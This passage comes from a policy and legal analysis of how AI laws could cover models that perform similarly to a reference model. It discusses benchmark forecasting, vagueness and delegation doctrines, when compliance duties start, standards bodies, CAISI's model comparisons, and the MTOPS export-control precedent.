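If the reference moves, the developer must also forecast how well the leading models will perform when its own is finished. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested six ways of doing this on past data. The best, which starts from release dates, had a typical error of 8 points, and the worst had a typical error of 20.

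They also forecast SWE-bench Verified scores for January 2026 of 54% for models in a simple harness and 87% for models in the best available ones. The best actual score that February was 80.9%, only about six points below the higher forecast. But the two forecasts are 33 points apart, so a developer can't know which one to plan around unless the law specifies the harness. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) says a forecast must also specify the benchmark's version, the computing budget, the scoring method and the date.

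If coverage depends on the gap between a developer's score and the leader's, the developer has to forecast both scores, and errors in either affect its forecast of the gap. If its forecast of its own score is typically off by 5 points and its forecast of the leader's by 8, its forecast of the gap is typically off by about 9, assuming the errors are independent. A fixed reference score removes the error from forecasting the leader's score.

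### What counts as a reasonable expectation?

SB 1047's clause covered a model if it "could reasonably be expected" to match the reference. The table shows how likely a model is to match the reference when its developer forecasts a score a given distance below it. It assumes that forecast errors follow a bell curve.

| Forecast shortfall | Chance of matching if the typical error is 5 points | If it is 10 points |
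|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 5 points | 16% | 31% |
| 10 points | 2% | 16% |

It isn't clear whether a 16% chance of matching the reference is enough for a model to be covered. "Could" suggests that a real possibility is enough, while "expected" suggests that a match must be more likely than not. If a real possibility is enough, developers with less accurate forecasts will have to comply more often. When such a developer forecasts a score ten points below the reference, its model has a 16% chance of matching, compared with 2% if the forecast were more accurate. A legislature could avoid the dispute by stating the required probability in the law.

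Large developers already forecast performance to plan their training runs. Krajewski and colleagues note that OpenAI forecast GPT-4's results on a set of programming problems from models trained with as little as a thousandth of the compute. It would be reasonable to require such a company to record its forecast, method and likely error before training. If it had forecast a match, it could hardly claim later that nobody would have expected one.

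A small developer may not have the means to predict its model's benchmark scores before training. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), most methods need either models of several sizes or benchmark results from a broad range of models. Neither is available for a new architecture or a single training run. Small experiments also take more work than they appear to. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) needed 256 combinations of training settings at each model size to find an accurate trend, and found no trend at all with four. The trend was in the models' errors at predicting text, which a developer would still have to convert into benchmark scores.

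Looking up what others have achieved takes much less work. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses results from about 7,000 models to estimate the score that only 2% of models exceed at each amount of compute. At 10^24 operations, that score is 42% on GPQA, 56% on MMLU-Pro and 54% on the hardest MATH problems. GPT-4o, the reference in the earlier example, scored 44%, 74% and 48% on the versions of these tests it was given. The test conditions may differ, but a developer planning an ordinary run of that size could reasonably conclude that its model wouldn't match GPT-4o overall.

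Zhang and colleagues found that such estimates held up well for later models on four of six benchmarks, but attainable scores in mathematics kept rising. A regulator would therefore have to update the table regularly. It could then treat a small developer's use of the current table as reasonable, unless the developer is distilling a strong model. In that case, the developer should look at that model's scores and at results from similar distillations.

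### Fair notice and vagueness

American courts can strike down a law as unconstitutionally vague if people can't tell what it requires, or if it is so open-ended that officials can enforce it arbitrarily. They apply this test more strictly to criminal penalties than to civil rules for businesses, which can take legal advice. A law isn't too vague just because it has difficult borderline cases or uses the word "reasonable".

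A clause like SB 1047's would probably survive a challenge to the whole provision, because it clearly covers some models and clearly excludes others. A developer whose model is close to the threshold would have a better case, especially if the state sought a penalty based on tests it had chosen after training. Publishing the tests, the margin and the test conditions before training would remove most of that objection, though the developer would still have to forecast its model's score.

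Uncertainty about which models the law covers causes problems even if the law is valid. *Legal Considerations* points out that some companies will do more than the law requires out of caution, while others will break it unintentionally. A small company may abandon a model that the law would not have covered.

### Can an agency decide what "similar" means?

If Congress passed a clause like SB 1047's, a federal agency might issue a rule defining "similar performance" as scoring within three points on four named tests. Courts used to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous law if it was reasonable, a doctrine called *Chevron* deference. The U.S. Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what the law means, and the agency's view counts only as far as it persuades them.

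*Legal Considerations* illustrates the change with a dispute over electric motors. In 2010, the Department of Energy defined "small electric motor" to include motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything over 1 horsepower was too powerful to be small. The court found the law ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, so it upheld the rule. Today a court would probably choose the definition it thought fit the law better.

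The agency's three-point margin would be hard to defend on those terms. Three points is no better a reading of "similar" than one or five, so the agency would have to persuade the court that Congress meant to let the agency choose the margin.

Congress can avoid the problem by expressly delegating the decision to an agency. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *After Chevron* (2024) explains that *Chevron* never covered discretion that Congress expressly delegates. LawAI, the institute that published *Legal Considerations*, gives the example of American pesticide law, under which a "pest" includes any organism that the head of the Environmental Protection Agency declares to be one. An AI law could likewise cover any model that an agency finds, using its own published tests, to perform similarly to the reference.

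The delegation has to be broad enough to cover benchmarks. If Congress authorised an agency only to update the compute threshold each year, the agency might have no power to use benchmarks when a new training method made compute a poor guide to capability.

### Limits on delegation

Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress can't hand its lawmaking power to an agency. In practice, it only has to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and the Supreme Court has struck down laws for violating the doctrine only twice, both times in 1935. The Court kept the intelligible-principle test in 2025, although some justices want a stricter one. To be safe, Congress could state which risks the clause should address and whether the reference should be fixed or moving, and leave the choice of tests to the agency.

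The major questions doctrine is a more immediate concern. It requires clear authorisation from Congress before an agency can claim power over a matter of great economic or political significance. *Legal Considerations* imagines a law that lets the Commerce Department set the "technical conditions" for a licensing scheme. The department uses a compute threshold for ten years, then adds a capability test to cover a new kind of efficient model. A sceptical court might decide that such general wording didn't clearly authorise the change. Congress can address this by mentioning benchmarks in the law from the start, even if the agency doesn't use them at first.

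An agency with clear authority can still be slow to act, because it normally has to publish a proposed rule, take comments and respond to them, which can take from several months to several years. Top scores on a benchmark can rise sharply in that time, as they did on SWE-bench Pro, so a rule that named particular tests could be out of date when it took effect. Congress can shorten the procedure by law, but a bill described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* would instead require Congress to approve any new definition the Energy Secretary proposed before it took effect. That would avoid most disputes over delegation, but Congress would have to act every time the definition needed changing.

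These doctrines apply to federal agencies. California's courts have their own rules on deference, and the EU AI Act gives the Commission express power to add benchmarks.

### When should the duties start?

Suppose a developer trains a model with 4 × 10^24 operations from 1 January to 30 April. Tests on 31 May show that it matches the reference, and the developer releases it on 30 June. When the developer's duties begin depends on how the law is designed.

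| Design | Duties start |
|---|---|
| Reasonable expectation | 1 January, if the developer should have foreseen the match |
| Duties only after testing | 31 May |
| Provisional trigger at 10^24 operations | 1 January, and the tests decide whether they continue |
| Advance ruling | 1 January or 31 May, depending on the ruling |
| Testing plus a 90-day grace period | 29 August |
| Official designation | When the official notifies the developer |

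If duties start only after testing, the developer doesn't need to forecast whether its model will be covered. This works well for duties tied to release, such as publishing a safety report, as long as the developer must test before release. But in this example, it leaves the model unprotected for five months.

A provisional trigger closes that gap. Heim and Koessler would allow precautionary measures based on compute if the developer can drop them when they prove unnecessary. The same idea could work below the usual threshold. A developer using more than 10^24 operations would have to secure the model and test it when training ends, and its duties would stop there if the model fell short. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, which both beat GPT-4o in the earlier example, would have been above that line. A distilled model trained with 5 × 10^23 operations would fall below it, so the law would still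 have to require a test before release for such models.

With an advance ruling, the developer describes its plans and the regulator says whether the law will apply, as tax authorities do for complicated transactions. A small company would get certainty without doing its own forecasting. The regulator would have to answer quickly and protect trade secrets, and its ruling could be wrong. A sensible ruling would protect the developer from penalties for the training period but still require tests at the end. It would lapse if the developer changed its plans substantially.

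Grace periods suit duties that take time to carry out. The FRONTIER Act, for example, gives a company 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer to publish its risk framework and hire an auditor. The same delay would make little sense for securing a model against theft. It also works poorly with a moving reference, because a model may spend four or five months in the leading group, and the delay could use up more than half of that time.

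Designation gives the clearest notice, because developers don't have to comply until they hear from the regulator, but it usually comes too late to affect training. It is best kept for models that the other methods miss. For most developers, a low provisional trigger followed by tests works better. They would know their first duties from an operation count, in line with SB 53's preference for early determination, and the more expensive duties would depend on measured performance instead of a forecast.

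## How could standards bodies fix the reference points?

A regulator can define "similar performance" precisely by publishing a specification that fixes every choice affecting the result. Official bodies have already produced parts of such a specification, including guidance on running tests, shared test software and published comparisons of named models. But no standards body has published a standard for deciding which models a law covers.

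### What a specification has to settle

The table gives one sample entry for each item. It uses GPT-4o and four older tests because Hobbhahn and colleagues used them in their example. A specification for today's leading models would need newer ones.

| What to fix | Illustrative setting | Do Hobbhahn and colleagues propose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | One dated version of GPT-4o | The model, but not the version |
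| Task set | MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond, MATH-level-5 and HumanEval, each in a numbered version | The tests, but not the versions |
| Harness | A numbered release of Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's test software | Inspect, as an option |
| Prompts and runs | Step-by-step reasoning, no worked examples, randomness setting of 1; one run of MMLU-Pro, average of three runs of the others | Yes |
| Answering budget | Equal for both models, and large enough that each finishes 99% of its answers | No |
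| Scoring rule | The four-test formula, which gives GPT-4o 0.99 | Yes |
| Margin | 0.10, so the line is 0.89 | No |
| Uncertain results | The measured score decides | No |
| Date of assessment | Day of release, and again after each major update | No |
| Expiry | Six months, extended if the regulator is late | Six-monthly updates, but no rule for lateness |
| Appeal | A retest by a different evaluator, if the developer asks within 30 days | No |

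Suppose a developer releases a model that scores 42% on GPQA-diamond, 72% on MMLU-Pro, 50% on MATH-level-5 and 89% on HumanEval. The formula gives it 0.91, which is 0.02 above the threshold, so the clause covers it. On appeal, the developer could show that a run had failed or that the answer key was wrong for some questions. It couldn't challenge the choice of GPT-4o or the size of the margin, which it could have disputed when the regulator consulted on the specification.

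The margin is a policy choice because it determines which models count as matching GPT-4o. With the margin of 0.20 used earlier, the line would be 0.79, so GPT-4o mini, OpenAI's smaller and cheaper model, would count with its score of 0.80. A margin of 0.10 would exclude it but still include Mistral Large, which scores 0.94. However, a narrower margin makes measurement error more likely to exclude a model that should be covered. With a margin of 0.10 and the standard error of 0.12 used earlier, a model exactly as good as GPT-4o would escape coverage about 20% of the time.

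A standards body needs to specify the version of the reference model because OpenAI has released several under the name GPT-4o. A regulator also can't keep a copy of a closed model without the developer's cooperation, so it might do better to choose an open-weight model of similar ability. Qwen2.5-72B scored 1.11, too close to GPT-4o for the four tests to separate them reliably. The regulator could store a copy of it and retest it whenever the conditions changed. It would still have to specify the numerical precision, because many companies run compressed versions of open models.

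If a specification lapsed before the regulator published the next one, no low-compute model would be covered in the meantime, which would reward delay. The final version of SB 1047 avoided this problem for its compute thresholds. *Legal Considerations* notes that the original thresholds would have stayed in force after January 2027 until the state agency adopted new ones.

Hobbhahn and colleagues want the regulator to update three things every six months: the tests, the instructions for running them and the threshold. Each new threshold should separate the weakest of the "most advanced" models from the strongest of the rest. But the regulator can't apply this rule until someone has decided which models are the most advanced. It could avoid this circularity by defining the most advanced models as those within a stated distance of the top score.

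They also suggest that a multidisciplinary expert group recommend benchmarks or create new ones. The EU may not need a new body for this, because the AI Act already asks its scientific panel to help the AI Office develop benchmarks and to advise on which models pose systemic risk.

### Guidance on running tests

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American agency that houses CAISI, published draft guidance on voluntary practices for benchmark evaluations in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guidance's three parts, which cover choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. A companion document, NIST AI 800-3, covers measuring the uncertainty in scores. NIST tried its statistical models on results from 22 language models and found that these methods often quantified uncertainty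 more precisely than current ones. A regulator could use such methods to work out how narrow a margin its tests can support.

NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, issued its own best-practice document in July. The document doesn't cover interpreting results, the step that turns two sets of scores into a finding that one model matches another. It also doesn't cover tests of agents, although many of its practices apply to them.

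Inspect is the closest thing to a common harness. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest it for Europe, and CAISI uses it in the United States. But two evaluators can get different results from the same software. CAISI reports that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, agent software and token budgets. Hobbhahn and colleagues also note that Inspect's basic agent lacks robust tools for editing code. A law that specified Inspect but not the release, the agent and the token budget would therefore leave much of the result undetermined.

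The formal standards committees have focused on other subjects. CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, the European committee that supports the AI Act, mainly writes standards for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. Its international counterpart, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, is best known for a standard on how organisations manage AI. MLCommons, an industry consortium, comes closer with AILuminate, a set of tests for unsafe answers that grades systems partly by comparing them with a reference system. None of the three has published a standard for coverage thresholds.

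A European standard might not determine which developers have duties under the AI Act, even if JTC 21 wrote one. Under Article 40, a developer that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to have met its duties, but Article 51 governs whether it has those duties.

### CAISI's comparisons with American models

CAISI already publishes findings that look much like those an equivalence clause would need. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, and concluded that it "performs similarly to GPT-5", which was then about eight months old. CAISI chose its tests in advance, including two with non-public questions, and controlled the token budgets and agent software.

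CAISI combines the results using the same S-shaped curve as the Epoch Capabilities Index, but gives every task the same slope. It gives equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, then converts each model's capability into points. A 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten.

| Model | Points, with 95% interval |
|---|---|
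| GPT-5.5 | 1260 ± 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 999 ± 27 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 ± 28 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 ± 46 |

CAISI calls the last two scores similar. The 51-point gap means that if GPT-5.4 mini solves a task half the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro should solve it about 57% of the time. CAISI doesn't specify how large a gap could be and still count as similar, which a regulator would need to know even though a research report can leave it out.

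On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. The six-month difference between this result and CAISI's could decide whether a law with a moving reference covers the model. By the earlier estimate, a model that equals the leader falls out of the leading group after four or five months, so V4 Pro would be inside the group on DeepSeek's tests and outside it on CAISI's.

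CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows why a clause might need more than one reference model. GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, performed similarly to GPT-5.2 overall, but in cybersecurity it performed similarly to the newer Claude Opus 4.6. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5–10% without a prompt that Z.ai supplied. That drop is about as large as many of the gaps a regulator would have to judge.

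In both reports, CAISI looked for the American model that best matched the results. An equivalence clause would name the reference model first, and CAISI's scale would work for that too. If the reference were Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro would fall 199 points short, which is more than any plausible margin would allow. A gap that size means its odds of solving a typical task would be about a third of the reference model's.

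CAISI's legal position is weaker than its methods. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that it had no permanent legal standing and that developers took part voluntarily. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the White House removed a new head of CAISI after four days, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. The GLM-5.2 report is dated July, so the halt was either temporary or incomplete, but a law still couldn't rely on reference scores that the White House can withhold.

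Other governments may also hesitate to adopt findings from CAISI, which has since been renamed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" among the centre's current tasks. The European Commission could still use CAISI's methods, but it would want to produce its own scores.

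### A classified threshold

The United States has one official test of coverage based on performance. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, requires agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency then determines the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The order doesn't mention training compute, so an efficient or distilled model could qualify. It also doesn't mention a reference model, so it isn't strictly an equivalence clause.

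The scheme is voluntary. Developers who take part can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and the order rules out using the scheme as a basis for compulsory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives 1 August as the deadline for defining which models are covered. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finalised the testing framework in August but had not released it.

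Secrecy makes it hard for developers to train on the tests or to aim just below the threshold. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch errors. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers.

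A classified threshold is tolerable in a voluntary scheme. If a law penalized developers above the threshold, it would raise the fair-notice problem in its most serious form, because developers could not find out where the threshold was. Congress could keep the questions secret but publish the reference model, the scoring rule and the margin.

### Four ways to write a reference point into law

The most cautious way is to cite a dated standard, such as the 2027 edition of a testing protocol. Everyone can see what the legislature or agency approved, and later changes have no legal effect until it approves them too. American federal agencies must cite a specific edition when they incorporate an outside document into their rules, because the approval covers only that edition. But the law still refers to the 2027 edition after its tests have saturated.

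A legislature could instead cite a standard "as amended", so that each new edition applies automatically. This keeps the law current, but it lets a private committee change who faces fines. American courts have sometimes rejected such provisions as an unlawful transfer of lawmaking power. The committee might also change a test for good scientific reasons without realising that the change would bring ten more companies under the law.

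Access is another problem with private standards, because bodies such as ISO usually charge for them. A small developer should be able to read the document that determines whether it has legal duties. In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public must have free access to standards that have legal effect under EU law.

A delegated act, such as one under Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act, keeps the decision with a public authority. The Commission would be accountable for the choice, but it would have to repeat the procedure for every change to the delegated act.

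An official list of reference models would be easier to update. An agency would publish the models' names, versions and recorded answers, and the law would refer to whichever list was in force. *Legal Considerations* describes a similar arrangement for chemicals. The US Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances that companies have manufactured in the country, and any substance not on the list counts as "new" and needs a licence.

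A list of reference models would also make a moving reference easier to comply with, because the list would stay the same between updates and developers would know which models to test against. But the agency could change coverage considerably by adding one model, and that model's developer might object to its use as a legal standard. The law should therefore require the agency to publish its reasons and let developers challenge an entry.

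### Industry influence

AI developers have much of the expertise that a standards body needs. They know how to get the best performance out of their models and can afford to send engineers to meetings. Khan (2026) warns in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that if such a body can revise its own standards, the companies with the most technical skill can keep influencing it. She was responding to an OpenAI proposal under which CAISI would develop evaluation methods with the companies it evaluates.

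Companies would not all want the same standard. A leading developer whose models exceed the compute threshold is covered regardless of the equivalence clause, so it may favour a wide margin that brings in its cheaper rivals. A developer just below the threshold will favour a narrow margin, or tests on which its models score poorly. A committee with members from both groups could still agree on rules that suit them both and harm companies without a seat, such as a testing procedure that only large developers can afford.

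Khan distinguishes voluntary guidance, which a body can revise informally, from binding rules, which an American agency generally has to invite comments and give reasons to change. She argues that open consultation helps prevent capture and lets companies plan. Maldonado proposes that CAISI write the definition of a frontier model in consultation with the private sector. CAISI's experience is mostly with voluntary work, and a definition with legal force would need a more formal process.

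A regulator could limit industry's influence by separating the tasks. Industry engineers could help write the instructions for running a test, where their knowledge is most useful. Officials would choose the reference model and the margin, since these determine how many companies the law covers. An evaluator with no financial interest in the result would run the tests used to settle disputed cases.

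### Can anyone update the reference every six months?

The usual procedures are much slower than the schedule that Hobbhahn and colleagues propose.

| Procedure | Time |
|---|---|
| Proposed update of tests and threshold | Every 6 months |
| Joint Research Centre's expert studies | 13 months from start to publication |
| EU delegated act | 3 to 6 months for objections, after drafting |
| American federal rule | Several months to several years |
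| ISO standard | About 3 years |

The proposal for six-monthly updates took more than a year to produce. The Joint Research Centre set up its pool of experts in September 2024 and published their studies in October 2025. An update should be quicker than the first version, but someone still has to choose tests, run them on dozens of models and check the results.

Formal standards work can fall far behind schedule. In 2023 the European Commission asked for standards on high-risk AI systems by April 2025, and JTC 21 missed the deadline. An ISO standard that took three years to develop would be a poor place to name particular tests, since even FrontierMath Tier 4 lasted only about fourteen months. It could instead cover things that change more slowly, such as how to report a standard error or record a failed run.

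Other steps besides public comment also delay American rulemaking. After publishing a final rule, an agency normally waits 30 to 60 days before the rule takes effect. If the rule is economically significant, review by a White House office typically adds several months. An agency can skip some of these steps for "good cause". In October 2023, for example, the Commerce Department waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule on sales of AI chips to China. A court might be less willing to find good cause for a routine update that the agency had known about for six months.

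A legislature can avoid most of this delay by letting the agency or the Commission go through the full process once, to adopt the scoring rule, the margin and the criteria for choosing reference models and tests. Every six months, it would then apply those criteria and publish a new list after a short consultation. The law would have to authorise this explicitly, and the criteria would have to be specific enough that the agency wasn't making new policy each time.

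Reviewing the tests every six months may also be too frequent for a law with a fixed reference, because the tests remain useful for longer. A review every two years, with a power to act sooner if a test leaks, would probably be enough.

### The supercomputer precedent

The United States has already tried to keep a legal definition up to date as computers improved. In the 1990s and early 2000s, according to *Legal Considerations*, export controls defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second (MTOPS). Ordinary commercial computers soon met the definition, and the Clinton administration repeatedly revised the threshold so that the controls wouldn't damage the American computer industry.

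Raising the threshold helped only until MTOPS became obsolete as a measure, and for several years the controls were "ineffective at best". One difficulty was that buyers could link many ordinary processors to do the work of a large machine, so the rating of a single computer no longer showed how much computing power they had.

Compute thresholds for AI could fail in the same two ways. If a threshold is set at the wrong level, an official who can change the number can correct it. Changing the number won't help if training compute stops being a good guide to capability. The FRONTIER Act doesn't let officials replace compute with another measure, and neither did the final version of SB 1047.

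Benchmarks have the same weakness, and they become outdated faster. An agency therefore needs the power to replace a saturated test as well as change the threshold. If it has kept the reference model, it can run that model on the new test to set a threshold at the same level of performance.

The MTOPS revisions also show that regulators are likely to face pressure to raise a threshold. Computer manufacturers could point to the sales they would lose if the threshold stayed low, while the harm from setting it too high was harder to see. The same will probably be true of AI. If a legislature chooses a fixed reference because the capability is dangerous, it should let an agency raise the threshold only on evidence that the danger has fallen, which the number of companies above the threshold doesn't provide.
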